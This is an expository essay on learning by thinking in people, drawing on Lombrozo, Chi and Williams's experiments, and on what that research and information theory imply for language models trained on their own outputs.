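# Learning by thinking in people, and what it implies for language models that train on their own outputs

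## What learning by thinking is, in people and in language models

Learning by thinking is gaining knowledge or ability through mental activity alone, without making new observations or being told anything. People do it when they explain something to themselves, run a thought experiment, imagine how an event would unfold, compare two things they already know, or reason their way to a consequence they had overlooked. This definition follows the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* (2019). Her later review, *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), extends the idea to artificial intelligence. This matters in practice because researchers increasingly train language models on text the models wrote, and the human case can look like a reason to expect this to work.

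Suppose three gears stand in a row, each meshing with its neighbour, and the left one turns clockwise. To work out which way the right one turns, most people, Lombrozo writes, picture the gears, set the left one going and "watch" the others. They find, without seeing any gears move, that the middle one turns counterclockwise and the right one clockwise. Mary Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004), a review of experiments on such problems, reports that people at first imagined each gear in turn. As they solved more problems, they noticed that any two meshing gears turn in opposite directions, and switched to using that rule. The rule also works for a row of fifty gears, which nobody could comfortably picture.

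Lombrozo gives a parallel example from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user asked it whether 420 is 60% of 700. GPT-4 answered that it is not. It then wrote out the calculation, 0.60 × 700 = 420, called its first answer a mistake, and concluded that 420 is 60% of 700. The user had not objected or given a hint.

Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) point out in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, use additional training and work for longer when answering. GPT-4's mistake is therefore no guide to how well current models do arithmetic. The example is still instructive because the model gave a wrong answer, did a calculation, and then gave the right answer with no outside input in between. But it is a single exchange, which can't support much more than Lombrozo claimed in the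 press release for the review, Cell Press' *Like humans, artificial minds can learn by thinking* (2024). Lombrozo spoke there of "what looks like learning by thinking" and said that ChatGPT will sometimes correct itself.

Han and colleagues compare thinking in people and in language models by function. They ask whether a process in the model does the same job as one in a person, such as detecting and correcting an error, even if the mechanisms differ. Calling the model's process "thinking" therefore doesn't have to mean that the model does what a brain does. This functional approach is enough for most of the comparisons that follow, but it leaves open whether processes that do the same job also have the same limits.

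### Recall, practice and thoughtful reading

Research on learning has mostly dealt with two sources of knowledge, observation through the senses and testimony from other people, spoken or written. Lombrozo treats testimony as a special kind of observation, since both bring in evidence from "outside the head". She contrasts them with learning by thinking, using the example of a child trying to work out what has a single eye but cannot see. If a friend tells the child that the answer is a needle, that is testimony. If the child finds a needle in a sewing box and makes the connection, observation has helped. If she works out the answer from what she already knows about eyes and needles, she has learned by thinking.

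If she heard the riddle last week, she may be remembering the answer. Recalling a stored fact adds nothing new, but from the outside it can look the same as working something out. The two are even harder to tell apart in a language model, because its training text may well have contained the fact in question. GPT-4's training text, for example, may have included the answer to 60% of 700. The only evidence against plain recall is that GPT-4 first answered wrongly and gave the right answer only after writing out the calculation. Lombrozo suggests that recall and thinking can substitute for each other, so a system with very reliable storage could look up what a system with noisier retrieval has to reason out or simulate again.

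Practice with feedback also resembles learning by thinking, but the learner gets new information from outside. *Theory Revision and Redescription* (Dixon and Kelley, 2007) describes a computer game in which 8-, 12- and 19-year-olds predicted which way the last gear in a system would turn and found out after each prediction whether they were right. Many of the younger players started with a wrong idea, for instance that all the gears turn the same way. When their predictions failed, many of them switched to tracing how each gear pushes the next.

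Many players went on to discover that the gears alternate in direction, which is harder to classify. This discovery did not depend on errors. It became more likely the more accurately a player had traced the motion on earlier trials and the closer together the recent tracings were. Only the last gear ever moved on the screen, so the alternation appeared only in the players' own tracing. Thinking therefore contributed to the discovery, even in a task built around feedback. But the players kept getting feedback that their tracing was correct, so it would be a stretch to say that they learned from thought alone.

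Another case is reading new material thoughtfully. Lombrozo describes a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which eighth-grade students studied a text about the human circulatory system. Some explained each line to themselves, while others read the text twice. The students who explained learned more, even though their explanations were often wrong. Chi's group suggested that stating a mistaken idea made it easier to notice that it conflicted with the accurate text. On that account, students still needed the text to correct the errors that explaining exposed. A language model is in the same position when it reasons carefully about a document someone has pasted into its prompt.

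### The pure case

In a pure case of learning by thinking, the thinker receives no relevant information from outside during the episode, such as new text, hints, feedback or an answer key. Everything the thinker works with came from outside earlier, through experience for a person and training text for a model. A question can set the problem as long as it does not give away part of the solution. This distinction can be hard to draw. The question to GPT-4, for example, included the number 420, which the model could compare with its result, but did not indicate whether the two would match.

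Experiments rarely meet the standard, because to show that someone has learned something, a psychologist has to present material that the person does not already know. In the typical study that Lombrozo describes, participants learn to sort unfamiliar objects into categories or work out what activates a machine. The experimenter prompts half of them to explain to themselves why an object belongs where it does, while the other half do something about as demanding, such as thinking aloud or describing the objects. Nobody receives feedback on an explanation. If the explainers then do better on a test, the difference must come from the kind of thinking they did, because both groups saw the same evidence and answered the same questions.

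This design isolates the contribution of thinking but does not remove observation, because the explainers find their pattern in objects they have only just seen. A request for an explanation may also be evidence in itself, since it implies that there is something to explain. Some experiments have tried to give both groups equal reason to draw that inference, and others have checked whether participants draw it at all. Lombrozo discusses this possibility in a footnote and concludes from these experiments that the inference does not account for the effects.

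Studies of analogy usually fall further short, because the researchers choose the analogy and give it to the participants. The better ones, in Lombrozo's account, give every participant the same helpful example and prompt only some of them to use it or to compare cases. These studies measure the value of making the comparison, but the researchers have already done what may well be the harder part, finding the right thing to compare.

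### Where a language model can keep what it works out

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a text. Its weights are the numbers that determine these predictions. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the predictions fit a vast body of text. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so every conversation starts from the same ones.

The context is the conversation so far, including the user's question and the part of the reply that the model has already written. Each word the model writes joins the context and influences what it writes next, which is how a model with fixed weights can correct itself. When GPT-4 wrote its first "No", its context contained the question but no calculation. A few lines later, the context also contained 0.60 × 700 = 420, which made a retraction much more likely.

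Intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. Researchers first elicited it by showing models examples. Lombrozo reproduces a well-known prompt about a man called Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. A standard prompt shows the model this problem with only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also shows that two cans of three make six, and that five plus six is eleven. Models that had seen the steps wrote their own steps on new problems and did considerably better on mathematical word problems and commonsense reasoning. In the earlier exchange, GPT-4 gave its answer before its working, which is why the user could see the mistake.

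None of this changes the weights. Developers can change them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more selected body of text. Self-training is fine-tuning a model on text it wrote itself. The model generates a batch of problems, answers or explanations, a filter may remove some of them, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. The updated model then writes the next batch. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) calls this the "generate-filter-retrain skeleton", and quite different methods share it. Some of them, including STaR, a method for training models on their own reasoning, return to the original model in every round and retrain it on all the text accumulated so far.

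The loop can start from a small set of tasks. Han and colleagues report that a model used a method called Self-Instruct to expand 175 seed tasks into about 52,000 instructions, and that training on them raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark by 33 percentage points.

How close such a loop comes to the pure case depends mostly on the filter. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several. STaR keeps a piece of reasoning if its final answer is correct, which requires an answer key. Other methods keep whatever answer most of the model's attempts agree on, or have the model grade its own work, at the risk of amplifying its biases. Each check against an answer key brings in outside information, so a model that trains this way is practising with feedback, much like the players of the gear game. The same is true of the training in *The Frontier Must Grow*, where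 a model with four billion weights proposed its own programs and an interpreter, the software that runs them, supplied the correct outputs. The model's accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled. A loop could count as pure only if it relied on agreement among the model's own answers, on the model's own grading or on no filter at all, and if the problems also brought in no new information.

### A better answer and a better model

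A language model can therefore learn by thinking in two senses. It can reach a conclusion within a context, as GPT-4 did, or its weights can change because of something it wrote. GPT-4's correction lasts only for that conversation. If it is asked the same question about percentages in a new one, with the same weights, it is as likely as before to begin with "No". Han and colleagues caution that, across the methods they review, better performance on a task is not always durable learning in the model's weights. Self-training does change the weights, so every later user gets the changed model.

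For the comparison with people, only a change in the weights counts as self-improvement. Many engineers use the term more broadly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) includes inference refinement, in which search, feedback or self-correction improves an output while the parameters stay the same. It also includes systems with outside verifiers and teacher models, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. This definition is reasonable for surveying a field that aims at automation, but it is too broad for asking what a model can gain from its own thinking. It counts a better answer as self-improvement even when the model hasn't changed, and it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the verifier's.

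Self-training involves both senses of learning. The model does its thinking in context, as it generates text, and fine-tuning then carries some of the result into the weights. Fine-tuning can also carry over mistakes, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research systems, warns of errors that reinforce themselves from round to round. In people, working something out and retaining it are not so clearly separate. Someone who has discovered the gear rule will probably still remember it later that day without further training, although people forget too.

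### Finding a flaw and forming something new

Lombrozo divides learning by thinking according to what it achieves. In corrective learning, the thinker recognises a flaw in an existing representation, meaning whatever in the mind or the machine stands for some part of the world. For example, people tend to believe that they understand zippers and microwave ovens quite well until they try to explain how one works. Trying to explain gives them a more accurate view of their own understanding, even if they learn nothing new about zippers. In generative learning, the thinker constructs a new representation, as the people in Hegarty's review did when they worked out the rule about meshing gears. It is puzzling how this can produce something new from old material.

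One episode can contain both kinds. GPT-4 calculated a result it had not yet written down, 0.60 × 700 = 420, and that result showed the flaw in its first answer.

Dixon and Kelley draw a similar distinction between revising an idea after errors and building a new one from repeated success. In their game, however, players were told when they had made an error. In pure corrective learning, the thinker has to notice the error without being told. GPT-4 did this with the percentage, but models do not always succeed. Han and colleagues cite research in which self-correction without external feedback failed to remove errors and sometimes made the results worse. Lombrozo uses "learning" in a sense that implies truth, so a model that argues itself out of a correct answer has not learned anything, and fine-tuning it on that text would train the mistake into its weights.

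## How thinking can add knowledge when no information comes in

A short argument seems to show that learning by thinking is impossible:

- Learning requires new information.
- Thinking alone brings in no new information.
- So nobody learns anything by thinking alone.

Lombrozo treats this as a paradox because both premises seem true but the conclusion is plainly false. She grants that in one sense thinkers gain no information, since they have only what is already in their minds, but they can still gain a good deal, such as the answer to a problem or the ability to draw a new inference.

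In one of her examples, I know that today is Wednesday and that I should keep out of a certain campus car park on Wednesdays, but I haven't realised that I should keep out of it today. Once I put the two facts together, I can park somewhere else and allow ten minutes for the walk back. I have gained no fact about the world that my beliefs didn't already imply. The argument only looks sound because "information" changes its meaning between the premises. If it means facts that the learner's beliefs don't already imply, learning doesn't require any, and the first premise is false. If it means whatever the learner can use, the first premise is true, but thinking supplies some, so the second premise is false.

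Drawing out a consequence is learning in the same sense that a mathematician learns something by proving a theorem from familiar axioms. The word could be defined more narrowly, but that definition would exclude both.

### Accessibility

Lombrozo's own answer is that thinking can make stored information more accessible, meaning easier for a given process to use. She uses numerals as an example. MCMXCIV and 1994 are the same number, but column addition works only on 1994, and the final 4 shows at a glance that the number is even. Converting the Roman numeral makes these tasks easier without adding information about which number it is. Lombrozo calls the mental equivalent "representational extraction", which means turning information that other processes could not use into a new representation that they can.

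In the parking example, it is easy to see where the conclusion came from because I could have stated both premises. The source is harder to see in explanation and mental simulation. Lombrozo describes experiments with Pacer in which people chose the most satisfying explanation for an alien's two symptoms. They reliably preferred explanations that left fewer causes unexplained, and they weighed this preference against information about probabilities. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, they almost never mentioned simplicity, and nobody named the number of unexplained causes. So a preference that people could not report served as a premise. Explaining led them to use it, and an explicit argument would probably have left it out.

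None of this guarantees that the conclusion is true. Lombrozo suggests that evolution, experience or, in machines, design has shaped these processes, so they should at least partly reflect how the world works. That gives some reason for confidence, though how much depends on the process and the subject. It also affects how to interpret the second premise, because some of what a thinker took in before the episode shaped habits of thought rather than beliefs.

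### Moving knowledge from habits into words

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith had a similar idea in the 1990s, which she called representational redescription. As Lombrozo summarises it, knowledge starts at level I, where it is implicit in a procedure, so a child can do something but can't use the knowledge for anything else. At level E1, it has become data that the rest of the system can use. At E2 it is conscious, and at E3 it is in a general code that the child can put into words. The players in Dixon and Kelley's gear game seem to fit this account, since they derived the alternation rule from a tracing procedure.

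Karmiloff-Smith speculated that only humans do this. Lombrozo thinks it may come in degrees, so that a rat's simulations might reach E1 and those of some primates might go a little further. Karmiloff-Smith judged that the neural networks of her day fell short, but her analysis didn't rule out that later systems could do it. Today's language models are hard to place on this scale because the knowledge in their weights is as implicit as any procedure and whatever they write is already in words, so the levels in between have no obvious counterpart.

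In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman applies the same idea to rationalisation, in which people act and then come up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Decades of research suggest that these explanations often misdescribe what caused the behaviour, but Cushman argues that inventing them can still be worthwhile. Instincts, habits and social norms don't come from reasoning, but biological evolution, reinforcement and cultural evolution have shaped them, so they tend to contain some true information about the world. Reasoning can't access that information directly, and inventing a rationale is one way to make it available. Cushman's general term for such transfers between mental systems is representational exchange.

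Lombrozo illustrates this with a child who always looks inside a shoe before putting it on. The child may just be copying a parent. When asked why, the child gives a plausible reason: there might be spiders. If that is why people in the community check their shoes, the child has learned something true that nobody said. The child worked it out by combining the habit, which partly reflects what other people know, with general knowledge of spiders.

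The child's story could be wrong. If the parent was actually looking for pebbles, the child would have a false belief and no way of telling, since the story fits the habit just as well. On a rival view, the purpose of rationalising is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners, and an accurate story would be a side benefit. The shoe example is an illustration rather than an experiment, so it shows how the transfer could work but not how often it produces true beliefs.

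### What the data processing inequality rules out

For language models, the claim that thinking brings in no information has an exact form. Let X stand for the facts we want a model to get right, W for its present weights and W′ for its weights after training on text it wrote. The mutual information I(X; W) measures in bits how much knowing the weights would reduce an ideal observer's uncertainty about X. One bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. According to the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, if W′ depends on X only through W, then

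I(X; W′) ≤ I(X; W).

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to self-training. In the proof, the information about X that the two sets of weights hold together equals I(X; W) plus whatever W′ adds to W, which is zero by assumption. It also equals I(X; W′) plus whatever W adds to W′, which can't be negative. So I(X; W′) is at most I(X; W). The random choices a model makes when it writes make the text more varied, but they add no information about the world because they are independent of it.

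The same goes for people. An hour of solitary thought can't add information in this sense if the person's state of mind afterward depends on the world only through their state of mind beforehand.

The inequality stops applying as soon as something else that is connected with X influences the new weights. Call it S. The limit then becomes

I(X; W′) ≤ I(X; W) + I(X; S | W),

where the last term is what S reveals about X beyond what the old weights hold. Suppose a model is evenly divided between four answers to a question, and a filter with an answer key keeps only the text that reaches the right one. The filter can pass on up to two bits, because it takes two bits to pick one option out of four. If the model's weights already settle the question, the key adds nothing. New human text, a different model acting as teacher and a person who picks the better outputs can all play this part. So can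 a developer who trains five versions and keeps the one with the best benchmark score.

A majority vote among the model's own answers can't add information about X, because the vote depends only on W and on chance. A frozen copy of the original model is an in-between case. Li and colleagues count fixed judges as outside signals, and such a copy can restore information lost in later rounds of training. But if the model gets no other help, no later version can hold more information about X than the original did.

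Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when an outside signal enters the loop, and that without one, collapse is the predicted outcome. The inequality alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It allows the information to stay the same, as they acknowledge, and they attribute the actual losses to finite samples and imperfect training. Their example is a judge model that had to infer unstated criteria and then grade responses by them. They trained it repeatedly on its own past judgements, and it became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses had not changed. This is a good warning about drift, though it comes from ongoing work and is reported without figures. But a bias towards rejection could reinforce itself in this way regardless of the inequality. The inequality also limits only how much information the weights hold,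 which is a separate matter from how well the model answers questions, as a small example shows.

### A hundred names in a ring

Suppose 100 people sit in a ring, and a learner has memorised who sits immediately to each person's left. There are 99 × 98 × … × 1 possible seating orders, so identifying the right one takes about 518 bits of information, all of which the learner already has.

The learner must now say who sits eight places to the left of Ana, using only one look-up per answer. The look-up gives Ana's neighbour. Ruling out Ana and that neighbour leaves 98 people, so the learner has to guess and is right about 1% of the time. What the learner has stored fully determines the answer, but reaching it takes eight look-ups.

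Working alone, the learner starts from each person in turn, follows the links eight times and writes down where it ends up. After 800 look-ups it has a second table with 100 entries, and one look-up in that table gives the right answer every time. Accuracy on this question has risen from 1% to 100%, although nobody has told the learner anything and it still has 518 bits of information about the ring.

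It gets odder if the learner throws the old table away to save space. Jumping eight places at a time around a ring of 100 brings you back to your starting point after 25 jumps, having landed on only every fourth person. The new table therefore describes four separate loops of 25 and leaves out how they interlock. There are 93,750 ways to fit them together, so the learner has lost about 16.5 bits. It now holds less information about the seating than it did when it could only guess, and it answers the question perfectly. A fall in information is compatible with a large gain in performance, provided the test asks about the right thing. (Asked who sits next to Ana, of course, this learner would now be in trouble.)

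All this assumed that the links were correct. If each link is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, all eight are right with probability 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 0.85. The learner still improves a lot, from 1% to 85%, but roughly 15 of its 100 new entries are wrong, and nothing shows which ones. If it then built a 64-step table by chaining eight of these entries at a time, only about 27% of the results would rest on correct links throughout. The learner needs some kind of check to find the wrong entries, and whether it can supply one itself is a separate problem.

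A language model that can follow the links one by one in its chain of thought, but can't answer directly, is like the learner with the first table. Training it on the answers it reaches would be like writing out the second table. So the data processing inequality allows useful self-training without a filter, although the model can't learn anything this way that its old weights did not already determine.

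### Counting only what a limited reasoner can use

Mutual information misses the change in the ring because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, the second table adds no information to the first. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this observer with a limited one. They fix a family of predictors the reasoner can use, then compare the family's best prediction of Y without any clue to its best prediction given a clue X. The usable information from X to Y is how much the clue lowers the prediction's average surprise, measured in bits. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

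In the ring, Y is the person eight places from Ana, and the reasoner is allowed one look-up. Before the look-up, Y could be any of 99 people, which is 6.63 bits of uncertainty. A look-up in the neighbour table rules out only one of them, so it provides about 0.015 usable bits. A look-up in the eight-step table identifies Y, so it provides all 6.63 bits.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone who has the public key could recover the plain text, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted and plain versions hold the same information about, say, an opponent's plans. But a real reader can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version until someone decrypts it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a neural network's representation can hold a lot of information about something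 in a form so tangled that the next process can use very little of it.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. I prefer the milder description in *Data Checklist* (2024), that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, but usable information is a different quantity that doesn't obey such a rule.

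The difference matters for how we think about outside signals. A proof checker's verdict follows from the axioms and the proof. For a model whose weights already determine the axioms, the verdict therefore carries no Shannon information at all, however hard the model would find it to work out. Chess gives a similar case. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, with the rules and no human games. The result of each game follows from the moves and the rules, so by Shannon's count AlphaZero learned next to nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this as a sign that something is wrong with the count. (A proof checker still disqualifies an episode as a pure case of learning by thinking, because a separate system does part of the work.)

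Their alternative starts from the shortest way to describe a body of data. You write a program that predicts the data, then spell out the leftover, which is whatever the program fails to predict. The best program is the one that gives the shortest total length for program and leftover while running within a fixed time. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing time can extract. The leftover looks random to such a learner. A string of coin flips has a large leftover and almost no epiplexity, and 010101… has very little of either.

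Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted it perfectly because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the output was effectively noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing time, a sign of high epiplexity. All three programs are about equally short and do the same amount of work. So computation can produce learnable structure from a simple rule, but the same amount of computation can also produce trivia or noise.

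The order of the data also matters, even though Shannon's measure gives the same value for either order. The researchers trained one set of models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second set had the harder task of working out the moves from the final position, and it extracted more structure. After further training on new tasks, it did about as well as the first set on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

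Neither experiment used text that a model had written for itself, so the two support self-training only indirectly. Some of the theorems also assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Their existence is widely believed but unproved. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. For example, the learner with the eight-step table has learned something real, but it doesn't help with most other questions about the ring.

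### Why writing out the steps helps a predictor

The ring learner had to take several steps because it had memorised only neighbours. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that language models are in much the same position. A text usually deals with a few closely related things. Encyclopedia articles about France name its capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few articles about France describe the climate of the capital. A model asked for the climate of France's capital may therefore do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

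Suppose you know A and want to predict C, and have rarely seen the two together. If some B lies between them, so that A tells you nothing more about C once you know B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summing over the possible values of B.

Suppose that A makes B 90% likely, and that C has a probability of 0.8 with B and 0.1 without it. Then the probability of C given A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A learner can pick up these probabilities from seeing A with B and B with C, without ever seeing A and C together. A model that writes a value for B and then predicts C is in effect sampling one term of this sum. Averaging its predictions over several attempts gets closer to 0.73.

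Prystawski and colleagues proved that an idealised learner who sees only neighbouring pairs in a simple chain of variables makes a less biased estimate by going through the variables in between than by predicting directly. For a pair that never occurred together, the direct estimate is no better than a uniform guess, while the step-by-step estimate is a blend of that guess and the true probability.

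The researchers then tested this with small language models. They generated random webs of 100 yes-or-no variables, kept ten with strong dependencies, and trained a model from scratch on a million samples from each. A typical sample showed only a cluster of variables close together in the web, and for 25 strongly related pairs, the two variables never appeared in the same sample. The models then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other. Models that first wrote out values for intermediate variables were much more accurate than models that answered at once. They did about as well choosing their own steps as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant steps didn't help, which suggests that the benefit came from the content of the steps and not just from writing more before answering.

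Writing out steps helped only when the models had learned reliable links between variables but had not seen the particular pair together. It made little difference when samples showed nearly all the variables at once. When the clusters came from a different web, variables that appeared together had little to do with each other, so the models never learned reliable links to chain and mostly relied on how common the target value was overall. For pairs that the locally trained models had seen together, direct prediction was already close to perfect.

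Where reasoning steps were useful, they saved a lot of data. A model that trained on local clusters and reasoned before answering was accurate after about 120 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). A model trained on nearly complete samples, including the critical pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people need so much less data than language models, since people also encounter the world in small, tightly connected pieces. The idea is attractive, but the experiment used artificial variables and no people, and real reasoning uses abstract principles that the experiment's webs of variables don't contain.

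### Why not work everything out in advance

A learner cannot draw every useful conclusion as soon as it has the premises, because there is no end to the questions it might be asked. For the ring, it could fill in the 98 remaining tables, which have 9,800 entries in total, but someone may then ask who would sit opposite Ana if two of the others swapped places. Each conclusion also takes time to draw and space to store, and a wrong one can cause errors in whatever the learner builds on it.

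Lombrozo attributes learning by thinking to limited resources and uncertain future goals. A reasoner that had unlimited resources and knew what it would need to know could work out the consequences of each observation immediately. People have little time and memory and don't know what they will need to know later, so they draw conclusions when a question comes up. Lombrozo expects learning by thinking to be especially common in any mind, natural or artificial, with these limits. She also expects machines to differ more from people as they escape the limits, or where they work in domains narrow enough to make their goals predictable.

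## What people learn by explaining to themselves

Much of the experimental evidence for learning by thinking comes from self-explanation, in which people explain material or events to themselves without feedback on whether they are right. In the original study, from 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to read part of a physics textbook and then talk through three worked examples, which gave the steps of each solution but not the reasons for them. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) report in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* that the four students who later did best on the problems got 82% right on average and had given 15.3 explanations per example. The other four got 46% right and had given 2.8.

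This is only a correlation, and it comes from eight people. Students who already understood more physics may have found it easier both to explain the steps and to solve the problems.

The 1994 experiment tested whether explaining causes learning. Fourteen eighth-graders explained each of the 101 sentences in a text on the circulatory system, and 10 others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the explainers and 22 among the readers. On the hardest questions, which the text did not answer directly, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Explainers with high scores on a school achievement test gained about as much as those with low scores.

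The explainers often went beyond the text. For example, the text says that the septum divides the heart into two sides, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. One student added that the septum is "like a wall" and stops the blood from mixing. The text described 22 parts but left out the purpose of 11. When the experimenter asked, the explainers worked out 73% of these purposes correctly, close to the 85% they got right when the text had stated the purpose.

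The groups differed in more than explaining, though. Chi and colleagues had meant the second reading to even out the study time, but the explainers took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the readers 1 hour 6 minutes. Some students needed two sessions, at least a week apart, and spreading study out helps memory in itself. The experimenter also asked the explainers what each of the 22 parts was for, and pressed them when an answer was vague. These questions pointed students towards what was worth thinking about, though they didn't give the answers away.

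### Eight robots and their feet

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, avoided most of these problems by inventing categories for people to learn. They showed 150 adults eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so sorting by body shape was easy but misclassified two robots. All the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat feet, so sorting by feet worked for all eight. This pattern was harder to spot because no two robots had the same feet.

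Half the participants typed an explanation of why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of the robot. Everyone spent 50 seconds on each robot, had a sheet showing all eight with their labels, and got no feedback. When the researchers asked at the end how glorps and drents differed, 26 of the 75 explainers gave the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. Two further experiments compared explaining with thinking aloud and with studying the robots however people liked.

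| What the comparison group did | Explainers who reported the foot rule | Others who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studied freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

In the first experiment, explainers were much more likely than describers to end up with the rule that had no exceptions. But explaining did not make people more likely to find a rule at all, since 40 explainers and 46 describers reported either the body rule or the foot rule.

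Closer attention to the robots can't easily account for this, because the describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did. But the describers tended to name particular shapes, such as triangles, while the explainers used more general terms like "pointy". Putting thoughts into words doesn't seem to be enough either, since people who thought aloud did that too. Noticing the exceptions doesn't seem to be enough either. In the second experiment, the researchers could check 51 of the people who thought aloud, and about two thirds of those 51 knew that the body rule had exceptions. Yet few people in the think-aloud group found the foot rule.

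Williams and Lombrozo told everyone in the second and third experiments that they would have to sort new robots later, so that both groups would have equal reason to look for a rule. In the third, they also asked participants how likely it was that a single feature separated all the glorps from all the drents. Explainers put the chance at 38% on average and the others at 42%, so being asked to explain doesn't seem to have hinted that such a feature existed.

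Explaining helped, but most explainers still missed the foot rule in each of the three experiments. In the first, the describers were better than the explainers at recognising the robots that fitted the body rule when they saw them again among similar ones, so explaining somewhat weakened memory for detail.

### A preference for broad and simple patterns

Williams and Lombrozo account for these results with the philosophical idea that explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern. If Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from someone, his cold is one case of how germs spread illness. On this view, an explanation is better the more cases its pattern covers, so people who try to explain keep looking for a broader pattern. "It has a square body" stops being a good explanation of why a robot is a glorp once you have seen a glorp with a round body.

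Explaining might help people think of the right pattern, or recognise that it is right once they have thought of it. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* reports an experiment that separated these two steps and found that explaining helped people think of the right pattern.

Young children also favour broad patterns when they explain. Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues, in *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, showed 42 five-year-olds a box that played music when certain blocks stood on it, though an experimenter secretly controlled it by remote. Each block carried two coloured Lego pieces. The colour of one piece predicted whether the box would play for all eight blocks, and the colour of the other predicted it for six. After each block, half the children explained why the box had or hadn't played, and the other half only said whether it had.

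The children then chose between a new block in the colour that had always gone with music and one in the colour that usually had. Those who had explained chose the colour that always went with music an average of 1.34 times out of 2, compared with 0.98 for the other children. Other questions showed that both groups had learned both patterns, so explaining seems to have affected which one they relied on.

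Explaining also draws people toward simpler hypotheses. Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of explaining on children's preference for simpler hypotheses*, showed 180 children aged four to six a picture of a garden with two sick carrots. Both grew in red soil, but one was near a broken sprinkler and the other was in the shade of a tree. The soil could have made both carrots sick, or the sprinkler could have harmed one and the shade the other. The researchers asked half the children why the carrots were sick and the other half whether they were healthy or sick. All the children then made predictions about a second garden, where the sprinkler and the tree stood in brown soil.

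Five-year-olds who explained made an average of 2.8 predictions out of 4 that fitted the red-soil explanation, compared with 1.8 for those who didn't explain. Guessing would give 2. The four-year-olds did no better than guessing whether they explained or not, and the six-year-olds favoured the soil explanation either way. Explaining seems to bring out this preference at one stage of development, but the evidence that the effect depends on age is borderline (p = 0.055).

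Whether these children learned anything is also debatable. Both explanations fitted the two sick carrots equally well, and neither was true, because the garden was invented. The study is good evidence that explaining changes what children infer, but whether it brings them closer to the truth depends on how often the simpler explanation is right in the cases they meet.

In another experiment with a musical toy, explaining led children to favor causes over appearances. In *Explaining prompts children to privilege inductively rich properties* (2014), Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues opened a block that had set off the toy and showed three- to five-year-olds a small red part inside. The children then had to say which of two other blocks also had something inside. One looked identical to the first but had not set off the toy, and the other looked different but had. Children who had been explaining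 were more likely to choose the block that had set off the toy. In a related experiment, explaining improved children's memory for causally relevant features and weakened it for superficial ones, much as adults who explained had remembered less detail about the robots.

### How large the benefit is

A 2018 meta-analysis pooled 69 comparisons from 64 studies, with 5,917 participants. Each study compared learners who were prompted or told to explain to themselves with learners who were not. The meta-analysis excluded studies that combined explaining with feedback or with another technique such as summarising. The average benefit was g = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.55 puts the average explainer ahead of about 71% of the comparison group.

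Explaining usually takes longer, as it did for the eighth-graders. The benefit was 0.72 in studies where explainers spent measurably more time, and 0.41 in studies where the groups spent about the same time. This difference was not statistically significant, and most studies didn't report how long each group took. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what explaining itself adds. But the extra time may sometimes be just as well spent on something else. When McEldoon and colleagues (2013) gave some elementary-school pupils extra mathematics problems to fill the time that others spent explaining, the two groups learned about equally well.

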